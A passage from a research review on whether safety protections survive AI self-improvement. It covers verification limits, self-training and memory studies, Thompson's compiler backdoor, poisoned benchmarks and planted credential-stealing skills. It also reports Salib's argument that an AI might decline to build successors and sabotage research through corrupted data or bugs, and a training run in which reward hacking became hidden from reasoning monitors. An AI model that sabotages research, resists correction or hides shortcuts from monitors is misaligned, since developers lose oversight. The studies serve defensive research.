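Critics of formal verification sometimes cite a more general barrier, Rice's theorem. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a checker that could always determine whether a program ever sends out the model weights could also determine whether any program *P* ever finishes. It would do this by checking a new program that runs *P* in isolation and sends out the weights if *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes.

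This rules out an approval check that accepts every safe upgrade, rejects every unsafe one and always gives an answer. A developer can still build a check that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. For example, banning every program that contains a network instruction would reject many harmless programs, but it would never accept one that uses the network. A developer can also require the system to supply a proof with each upgrade, because checking a finished proof is a routine computation even when no general method can find one. Programmers regularly prove properties of particular programs, and they often write those programs to make the proof easier.

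Rice's theorem also concerns programs with no limit on memory or running time. A neural network of fixed size, which takes inputs of limited length and does arithmetic to a fixed precision, has only finitely many possible inputs. A computer could check them all in principle, but in practice there are far too many. Verification methods that avoid listing the inputs also scale poorly to larger networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For large models, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required more than undecidability.

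### When a rational agent keeps its goals

A successor could satisfy every property its parent proved and still pursue a different goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this would happen. It considers agents that can rewrite both their policy, which determines how they act, and their utility function, which determines how they value outcomes. The paper compares three ways an agent can evaluate the future and finds that whether self-modification is harmless depends on which one the agent uses.

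Consider an agent that values correctly sorted parcels:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the utility function it would have in that future. It can therefore do best by adopting a function that gives every outcome the maximum score, after which it has no reason to sort parcels.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current function but does not take into account that its actions could change how it later behaves. It may overwrite its own sorting code by accident, because its predictions don't include the damage.
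- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its current function and does predict the effects of changing itself. It foresees that a version with different goals would sort fewer parcels, so it does not make that change.

The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is realistic, meaning that it evaluates futures in the third way. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that score at least as well as the best alternative under its current utility function.

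This result assumes an agent that always finds the best plan and correctly predicts what each modification will do. A real system that trains a successor can do neither. The idealized agent also preserves whatever goal it already has, so if the developer specified that goal badly, the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to resist correction.

### Would an AI decline to build its successor?

A system that cannot be confident its successor will share its goals may have reason not to build one. Salib (2024) argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* by applying the usual case for human caution about advanced AI to the AI itself. A more capable system with different goals could compete with its creator for resources or shut it down, whether the creator is a person or a machine. Salib uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, for systems that act as if they had such states.

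Salib gives two reasons why an AI could fail to pass on its goals by copying the objective its developers trained it on. First, if the objective rewards a system only for the paper clips it makes itself, a copy with the same objective would be a rival. Second, a trained system may not pursue its training objective at all. In one experiment Salib cites, an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in an environment where keys were scarce. When it later had twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. To pass on its goals, an AI whose goals differ from its training objective would have to find its actual goals among billions of parameters, which is also one of the main difficulties for people trying to align AI.

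The prediction depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor. A system that recognises the danger before it can align a successor will stop improving itself until it has solved alignment, but if it can already align a successor, it has no reason to stop. Salib expects recognition to come first because a system only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Improving AI also takes expertise in machine learning, and alignment is probably harder still, since there seem to be far more ways to build a capable system than a capable and aligned one. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

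One objection is that a system can improve in many ways that pose little threat to its goals, such as running on faster chips, acquiring better tools or starting temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would still compete, and that a large increase in speed might by itself change a system's priorities. This reply is weakest for small changes that the system can test one at a time. Keeping a backup offers limited protection, since a version whose goals have already changed may have no reason to restore the old one.

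A system might also expect its developer or a competitor to build a successor anyway. In that case, an imperfectly aligned successor that it helped shape could serve its goals better than one it had no part in. Salib suggests that AIs might avoid such a race by coordinating, perhaps by showing one another their code, and that this would be easier for the first few capable systems than it is for dozens of human laboratories.

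The more basic difficulty is that companies, not AIs, currently decide whether to build the next model. The argument concerns systems that choose for themselves. Salib excludes narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals, while warning that people could use such tools to improve AI. Today's models fall in between. They can explain the risk, yet they carry out a growing share of the research on their successors when people ask them to. METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic have risen faster since October 2025, rather than levelling off. This is only weak evidence about what an AI would choose if the decision were its own, but it means developers cannot assume that AIs' reluctance will slow the process.

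Reluctance would also create a security problem. Salib proposes that AIs might corrupt research data, add bugs to code or produce misleading results to stop people from building more capable systems, and suggests that this could save humanity from a dangerous mistake. To the developer, it would be sabotage by a trusted part of the improvement mechanism. Solving alignment for successors would remove the motive for sabotage, but it would also remove a misaligned AI's reason to hold back from improving itself, since it could reliably pass on its goals.

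### Proof in practice

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a way to use proof without requiring a system to endorse its own reasoning. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check the result without understanding how the AI works internally.

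The permission-checking agent from the previous section shows how much a safety proof depends on its world model. If the model assumes that withdrawing permission always changes the token's version number, a verifier could prove that the program with the stored permission never acts without authority. That proof would remain valid even after delegated permission made the assumption false. A better proof of the same statement would not have helped, because the error was in the model's description of the service.

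Andrew Dickson makes a general version of this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols and models, and the physical world matches a model only approximately. Dickson argues that for many serious threats, such as the effects of a new biological agent on the human body, nobody has a model precise enough to support a strong guarantee, or the detailed measurements it would need. The criticism is strongest for claims about what an AI's outputs will do in the world and much weaker for claims about which files a program can open, since engineers designed the file system and can describe it exactly.

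The labor that proofs require has been another limit. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, matched its specification. Their *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) reports that the proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. A developer could not repeat that much work for every upgrade to a system that changes daily. The original proof also assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

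AI may be rapidly reducing the time it takes to find proofs. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. A small program, such as the core of the proof checker Lean, can verify every step of such a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. The same approach suits self-improvement, because an untrusted system can search for a proof about its own upgrade and a simple checker can verify it. If the search takes hours instead of years, developers could require new proofs for sandboxes, permission checks and update software whenever any of them changes. Faster search would also make it more practical to avoid Scrivens's limit on imperfect checks.

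The mathematical results are only indirect evidence of how much work it takes to verify software. Software proofs are often long because they cover many cases, even when no single case requires a deep idea. A famous conjecture also has a precise statement that mathematicians agreed on before the AI began work. No such statement exists for "this model will not help someone build a weapon", and writing one would require a formal definition of "help". Even "nobody can copy the model weights" requires a world model that includes staff, hardware faults and signals that leak from equipment.

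Making proofs easier to produce can also make a poor specification more dangerous. If the system that searches for proofs is also allowed to revise the specification, it can succeed by proving something weaker, just as an agent can pass a test suite by removing the difficult tests. A proof checker such as Lean would accept the weaker theorem because it checks only whether the proof establishes the stated conclusion, not whether that conclusion is what the developer meant to require. Somebody still has to read the theorem statement and compare it with the system in use, and do so again whenever an upgrade changes either one.

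## Do protections weaken when systems update themselves?

Few AI systems in use have protections that are proven to hold. A model declines to write malicious software, or an agent avoids a phishing site, because of its training, and later training or experience can change that behaviour. Even without an attacker, upgrades meant only to make the system better at its work can cause this change.

### Fine-tuning and self-training

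Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its coding. In 2024, Qi and co-authors found that this can weaken a model's safety even when the examples are harmless, a result that Pu and colleagues cite as background to recursive self-improvement. The models tested are now several generations old, and people had chosen the training data. Later work asked whether safety also weakens when a system produces its own training data.

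Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in an agent's underlying model, memory, tools, and workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

Shao and colleagues tested several systems before and after self-training, including Absolute-Zero, which sets itself coding problems and then solves them. Every model trained on its own data gave fewer safe responses afterwards, although the data contained nothing openly harmful. When they ran the training for 200 steps and tested every ten, safety declined gradually rather than at any single step. An extra round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

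A likely reason is that the training rewards only solved problems, so nothing stops the weights behind refusals from changing. Gong and colleagues distinguish six overlapping forms of risk from repeated upgrades. They call this one safety-property erosion, in which a previously reliable constraint weakens while task performance improves.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by choosing its own practice tasks, also became less safe after self-training. It had previously refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

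The Absolute-Zero result is weaker evidence about commercial products because the starting models were base versions. These usually have not had most of a developer's safety training, so they had less protection to lose. However, the decline also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter model that had received such training.

### Memory

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, because many agents save notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent that turns its earlier attempts into general strategies. The agent, running on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs before they asked it to write harmful software. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share it carried out rose from 0.6%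 to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests.

Memory can also change an agent's goals. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth, then abruptly began behaving unsafely. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. Gong and colleagues call such a shift in working priorities intent drift. The case also fits what they call error accumulation, since each further refund that pleases a customer makes the original mistake seem correct.

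Shao and colleagues then wrote 40 histories by hand, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. With these histories in memory, seven leading models of 2025 chose an action that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the histories, the models never chose such an action. In one case, a medical agent whose past reassurances had been well received told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Because the researchers built the misleading pattern into the histories, the 71.8% measures how strongly such a pattern affects an agent, not how often one arises in normal use.

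Ordinary experience has a smaller but consistent effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, across seven models and three benchmarks. When agents kept learning during use, the share rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level.

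One explanation might be that saved experience makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can distract a model from its safety instructions. To check, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra descriptive text of the same length. The results for harmful tasks in a web browser were:

| Model | No experience | With experience | With text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
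| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and mostly found records of how to complete a task, with nothing about when to stop. A note on lighting a fire, for example, is harmless for cooking dinner but dangerous in another setting. Retrieving more of these notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless on its own.

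Gong and colleagues count this as experience contamination, a category that covers false or biased records as well as ones planted by an attacker. A successful strategy can contaminate memory if the agent saves it without the conditions that made it safe. They also cite EAL-Bench, a benchmark that links false memories of having permission to unauthorised actions. An agent that checks its notes instead of the permission service could fail this way with no change to its code.

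Saving refusals makes agents safer but less useful. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience. When memory kept only records of the agents carrying out these tasks, their behaviour became steadily less safe. Keeping records of refusals as well prevented most of this decline, but the agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks because they began refusing those too. A developer who measured only safety would miss this loss, while one who measured only completed work would have a reason to delete the refusals.

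### Tools and workflows

Agents also write small programs and save them for later use. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first task would be useful in the second but could be dangerous there. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives and later use it on an archive that contains a file path pointing to a protected system file. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Some tools were flawed, and others were sound but lacked a check that the new situation required.

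In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Like the note about fire, the tool stayed in use after the conditions it suited had changed.

The tool experiment shows that a mistake in one task can cause harm in another, which is a reason to test a saved tool again when its use changes. It doesn't show that agents become worse at writing tools, because it has no before-and-after comparison.

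The workflow experiment does have such a comparison, and the loss was large. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps, for 20 rounds on coding problems. The agent started by writing a single answer. The best workflow the search found had it write three answers independently and then pick one. Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and completed requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

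The trouble came from the step in the new workflow that picks an answer, which tended to select the most detailed one. Working malware is more detailed than a refusal, so this step tended to select the malware, even though the model was the same as before and nothing in the workflow looks dangerous.

If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, and the agent refuses only when all three end that way, it refuses 0.363³ of the time, or about 4.8%, which is close to the observed 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are not really independent, so part of the match may be luck, but the calculation shows that extra attempts could lower the refusal rate by about this much without any change in the model's own tendency to refuse.

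AFlow accepted the workflow because it scored well on coding, and the score did not include refusals. Gong and colleagues call this selection distortion and propose a way to measure it. Let *r*ₖ be the measured risk of candidate upgrade *k*, *q*ₖ its share among the proposals, and *p*ₖ its share after selection. The shift in risk caused by selection is then

Δ = Σₖ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ − Σₖ *q*ₖ*r*ₖ

Suppose an improvement mechanism proposes two upgrades equally often, and one leads to harmful actions in 10% of tests and the other in 30%. The average proposal has a risk of 20%. If the approval check always selects the riskier upgrade because it solves more problems, the risk shifts by +10 percentage points from that average. To calculate this shift for a real system, a developer has to keep the rejected upgrades and test them too.

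### When an unsafe success becomes a skill

A skill is a written procedure that an agent saves and follows in later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the procedure contains a harmful step. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server. The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends the new settings file to an outside server, although nobody asked it to. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

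For this to happen, the agent has to write the harmful step into a skill, retrieve that skill later, and follow it. To observe these steps separately, Mao and colleagues erased everything between tasks except the skill library. Each test alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They ran 25 tests on each of 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method.

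In all 21 combinations the agents wrote unsafe skills, in 19 they retrieved them, and in 15 they caused harm in the new session. Learning skills made the agents better at harmless work in 15 combinations and more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17. Gong and colleagues would class this harm as risk inheritance, because it persists in something derived from the original event after that event is gone.

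The harm in this experiment began with an attacker, unlike in the memory and workflow studies. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. So the experiment is mainly evidence that unsafe lessons persist, and only weak evidence that they arise without an attacker.

The rate may also vary between agents. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, harm in the new session was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Most of the increase came from the first three tasks. Mixing harmless experience into the same updates did little to remove the unsafe skill.

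### A training change that spoiled a measurement

Developers can detect some misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut that earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. Reading the reasoning can become a less reliable check if training acts on the reasoning as well as on the result. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing training run that had acted on both.

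Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

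A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking by more than half when it was growing. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

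This differs from the other cases because the training damaged the evidence for a protection, whether or not it also weakened the protection itself. Evaluator drift, a closely related problem that Gong and colleagues group with selection distortion, occurs when the criteria for judging upgrades change between versions. This can happen when a model acting as judge has learned from outputs that earlier judges preferred. A stricter judge can make an unchanged system look worse, and a more lenient one can hide a decline.

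Gong and colleagues suggest separating the two by having old and new judges score the same saved versions. This would not have been enough in Google's case, because the criteria stayed the same while the text they applied to became less informative. Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions.

The consequences may extend beyond coding tasks. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to exploit their rewards later misbehaved in other ways. If a training run makes this exploitation harder to see, the developer may also miss an early warning of wider problems.

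### Lost abilities and lost protections

A self-improving system can lose ability without losing its safety protections. In model collapse, a well-known example, developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models without enough real data, and the later models gradually lose the rarer patterns in the original data. A collapsed model may write dull or inaccurate text and still refuse every harmful request. Pu and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents, where a growing collection of skills can make it harder to find the right one. Gong and colleagues distinguish such losses from the loss of a protection, which a developer has to test against a specific safety property.

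An agent that is not competent enough to complete a harmful task will look safe, and an upgrade that makes it more competent will then look like a loss of protection. This probably happened to some extent in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the saved experience helped the agent format its commands correctly. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the study, carried out the fewest harmful household tasks both before and after gaining experience, but this may be due more to limited competence than to caution.

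The agent has become more dangerous whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent used to refuse and no longer does, the developer has to restore the refusal. If it never refused and only failed at the task, there was no protection to restore, and the developer had mistaken incompetence for safety. Reporting refusals and completed tasks separately, as Shao and colleagues did for SE-Agent, makes it easier to distinguish the two cases.

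If an update makes a system worse at some task, any protection that depends on that task also weakens. For example, a model that reviews code for security flaws may become worse at finding them after an upgrade. It would still refuse the same requests as before, but the approval check that relies on its reviews would be weaker.

### Where protections held or improved

The evidence does not show that every update weakens protection. In Mao and colleagues' study, six of the 21 combinations caused no harm in the new session. One learning method, SkillOpt, caused no such harm with any of the four agents, although it wrote unsafe skills. With one agent, those skills were very general, but the agent never retrieved them. An unsafe skill in a library may never lead to harm, but it remains a risk because a later change to how the agent searches the library could bring the skill into use.

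Pressure to perform well can even remove unsafe skills. Mao and colleagues tested a version of their system that ranked and discarded skills by usefulness, with no information about safety. Compared with ordinary skill learning, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 8.0%, and the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 53.3% to 72.0%. This is possibly because a step that leaks data doesn't help with ordinary work, so skills that contain it score no better than others. Adding safety checks reduced harm further, to 4.0%, but the agents then completed only 40.7% of the harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues found a similar loss of usefulness when agents remembered their refusals.

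Developers also use fine-tuning to strengthen protections. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* concludes that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, is a particularly effective stage for changing Gemini's safety behaviour. Because safety behaviour is this sensitive to fine-tuning, careless fine-tuning can damage it.

New commercial models often improve on their predecessors too. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls that model's resistance to hidden malicious instructions world class and notes that it makes up facts less often than before. He also reports that it recognises much more often when it is being tested, and finds it unclear how this affects the results. Scores from such a model are therefore harder to interpret than those from an older one.

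### Short runs and fixed mechanisms

Most of these experiments were short. SE-Agent learned for three rounds, AFlow searched for 20 rounds, and each of Mao and colleagues' tests had 21 tasks. Zhao and colleagues continued some runs for more than 800 steps and saw safety keep declining, but they note that an agent in real use could go on learning indefinitely. The results so far are consistent with safety leveling off at a lower value, continuing to fall, or recovering once someone notices and adds a test.

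The systems were also much smaller than those now doing research at AI companies. The models whose weights Shao and colleagues studied had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Mao and colleagues ran all their agents on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. More capable models may be better at recognising a bad lesson. The experiment with hand-written histories gives some support for this, since GPT-5 made unsafe choices least often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also among the strongest models at the time, made them most often.

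The most important gap in these experiments for recursive self-improvement is that the improvement mechanism stayed fixed. Absolute-Zero changed its weights but not its training method, and AFlow changed the agent's workflow but not its own search method. A system that could also revise its improvement mechanism might add the missing safety tests or remove tests that slow it down, and these studies don't show which is more likely.

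Each experiment also changed mainly one part of an agent, whereas real systems change several at once. Gong and colleagues list as an open problem whether upgrades that are safe separately remain safe together. For example, a service agent might learn from experience that refunds earn high ratings. This does little harm as long as a second agent has to approve every payment. A separate upgrade might drop that approval for small payments to save time, which also does little harm if the first agent rarely offers refunds. Each upgrade could pass its own test, but together they would let the agent give away money.

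## Can one compromised upgrade infect all later versions?

Most of the losses described so far had no attacker behind them. An attacker could try to use a single upgrade to plant contamination (a harmful instruction, tool or data item that stays in the system) that every later version would inherit. Programmers have known since the 1970s that this can happen to a compiler, the program that translates human-written source code into the machine code a computer runs.

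### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the best-known version of the argument. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, began with two harmless facts. First, a program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material attached to it. Second, a compiler written in its own language can pass on information that no longer appears in its source. For example, a C compiler has to translate the symbol "\v" into character number 11, the vertical tab. The first time, a programmer has to write the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once that version has been compiled, the source can define "\v" as "\v", because the existing compiler fills in the 11 and passes it on to every later compiler.

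Thompson then did the same with a flaw. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He compiled the altered source, installed the resulting compiler, and put the original source back.

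Compiling the clean source did not remove the flaw because the installed compiler was the altered one, so every new compiler built from that source also contained the flaw. Inspecting the source could not reveal the flaw because the source no longer contained it. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The compiler was the root of trust for every program on the machine, including later versions of itself.

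*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* collects evidence that Thompson actually carried out the attack by building the compiler and having other programmers use it, though he never released it more widely. A mistake in his code made the compiler one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. The users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what it was.

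### Checking one compiler with another

The classic reply is diverse double-compiling, an idea of Henry Spencer's that David A. Wheeler developed and proved correct in a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, a compiler that compiles its own source, it works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler. The resulting program will differ from the suspect one, because two compilers translate the same source differently, but it should behave as the source says.
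2. Use that resulting program to compile the same source again. Since it behaves as the source says, it should produce what an honest version of the suspect compiler would produce.
3. Compare this output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the two are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source. Thompson's compiler would fail the comparison unless the second compiler contained the same alteration. An attacker would have to corrupt both, and the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that he had corrupted on purpose. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building an entire operating system, later got identical results on three systems with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because versions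 of one compiler are too similar.

Passing the test means that people can rely on reading the source, but a harmful step written openly in the source would still pass.

Very little of this carries over to a trained model. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, but training on many processors at once usually gives slightly different weights each time. Engineers can remove much of this variation, but that adds expense, and they would then have to pay for a second training run. Even a perfect match would establish little, because the closest thing a model has to source code is its training data, which nobody can read in full. In recursive self-improvement, a compromised model would also have written part of its successor's training data.

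A second model can't serve as the second compiler either, because two uncompromised models asked to improve the same agent will write different code, and there is no reason for the results to converge. The method is still useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as a sandbox or a permission checker, which developers can rebuild and compare.

Some self-improving agents should be easier to inspect than Thompson's compiler, because their model stays fixed and their upgrades consist of code and written instructions. Any flaw in such an upgrade is in plain text, where a reviewer can find it.

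### Three agents and a poisoned benchmark

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether an attacker could contaminate agents of this kind by controlling only the benchmark they use to measure themselves. They studied three research systems:

- **The Darwin Gödel Machine** runs its coding agent on a benchmark, has a model diagnose the failures, and lets the agent carry out the proposed change to its own code. It keeps a family tree of versions and usually builds on those with high scores.
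- **SICA**, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, mostly changed the written instructions given to its coder in these experiments. Each generation builds on the best version so far, after three AI reviewers have looked at the proposed change.
- **Hyperagents**, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a meta-agent that rewrites the instructions of a task agent and can also rewrite its own.

Each benchmark had five small programming tasks that involved fetching data from a web server. A program normally checks the server's certificate first, to make sure the server is not an impostor. In the clean benchmark, the certificates were valid. In the poisoned one, they failed the check, so only code that skipped the check could pass the tasks. Skipping the check can be legitimate, for example on a company's internal test server, but it is dangerous as a general habit.

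After several generations, Roesner and Kohno gave the evolved agents 10 neutral tasks, three times each. The tasks used ordinary public addresses with valid certificates, so none required skipping the certificate check. The table shows the number of insecure solutions out of 30 for each run.

| System | Model | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
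| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | no run |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | no run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

All 30 solutions in a run come from one evolved agent. Counted by run, seven of 11 poisoned runs produced a contaminated agent, and none of the eight clean runs did. Even this count doesn't show how often such an attack would work in practice, because Roesner and Kohno first tried five kinds of flaw and concentrated on the most promising. With a different flaw, in which the agent stops verifying signatures on login tokens, the three systems wrote insecure code in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions, up from zero before evolution.

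The contaminated agents also skipped the certificate check on tasks unlike the benchmark. When fetching data was a small part of a job, such as installing a software package, they skipped the check in 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions. The code otherwise worked, so a user who tested only that would have seen nothing wrong.

### Where the attack failed

The attack failed on the Darwin Gödel Machine in its original form. The system's diagnosis prompt calls for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the system never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno therefore rewrote the prompt to encourage reusable code. They point out that a real attacker could supply only the benchmark and so could not have changed the prompt. The successful runs show how contamination would spread through the system, but not that the published version is vulnerable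 to their benchmark.

The choice of model mattered too. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped the check by default but never used the tool. In the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that left the check on by default. The same model failed to preserve the check in SICA and Hyperagents, whose prompts set an open-ended goal and don't warn against fitting the benchmark. The difference in prompts may explain this, but the experiments changed several things at once, so they cannot isolate its effect.

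Greater ability did not always help. In early runs, Sonnet 4.5 was skilled enough to find the hidden reference solutions in the project's version history, which exposed it to the insecure method they contained. Roesner and Kohno blocked access to these solutions before the main experiments.

### What the AI reviewers did

SICA's three reviewers read every proposed change, but the insecure instructions still passed. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed making the rule "universal and unconditional" and objected only to complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposes changes described the rule as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested restoring a conditional version. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the rule survived unchanged because the system passed the benchmark by skipping the check.

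Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto anything that raised a security concern. In the first generation it approved the rule, reasoning that the rule applied only to a test environment and that the agent would otherwise fail. Half of the solutions to the neutral tasks were then insecure. In the next generation the same reviewer insisted on trying the secure method first, and all the solutions were safe. A dedicated reviewer can therefore help, but this was one short experiment, and the reviewer initially approved the flaw. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the software enforces regardless of the benchmark score.

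Unlike Thompson's backdoor, which was invisible in the source code, this flaw was in plain language throughout. The reviewers read the harmful instruction and judged it by its score. A conventional code scanner would probably have caught it because it is a well-known bad practice, but an attacker could look for a less familiar flaw.

### Whether clean upgrades remove the flaw

A developer who discovers the poisoned benchmark might replace it and carry on. To see what would happen then, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve further under four conditions. The table shows how many of 30 neutral solutions were insecure afterwards.

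| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One built with knowledge of the flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Evolution on the clean benchmark did not remove the insecure tool or rule. The benchmark's servers had valid certificates, so code that skipped the certificate check still passed, and nothing in the results favored deleting the rule. Roesner and Kohno had added a certificate task to the general security benchmark, but its wording did not mention HTTPS. Without that cue, the agent used the insecure tool or rule only about half the time, so it often passed by chance. It continued to write insecure code for the neutral tasks, which did contain the cue.

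Only the benchmark built with knowledge of the flaw made a large difference, and it removed the flaw completely only in Hyperagents, which deleted the instruction. SICA rewrote the instruction to apply only when a task explicitly involves such certificates, which made all 30 solutions safe but left part of the instruction in place. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a second, safe tool but kept the insecure one and still used it in eight solutions.

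This persistence is weaker than that of Thompson's compiler, which put the flaw back whenever someone tried to build a clean version. The rule lasted because each version started as a copy of the one before and no test penalised it, but the agents did nothing to restore it. A developer who knew where to look could have removed it by deleting the text. Pu and colleagues treat the Hyperagents result as evidence that a security failure in later successors can begin with bad feedback during evaluation, which is a reason to check the benchmarks as well as the upgrades.

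### Agents that copy harmful code themselves

Deleting a compromised original is not enough once an agent has copied it. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that keep a library of small programs called skills. For each task, the agent retrieves the five skills whose descriptions match best, reads them, then writes and stores a new one. Public libraries of this kind accept contributions from strangers.

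Wu and colleagues placed eight harmful skills among 232 ordinary ones. Each harmful skill contained code that would send passwords and keys to an attacker, surrounded by material that made the code look like a required part of any skill. Agents could read the planted skills as examples but could not run them by name. Wu and colleagues tested how often an agent would reproduce the harmful part in a new skill, which they call self-poisoning. They ran the experiment in an isolated environment with fake passwords.

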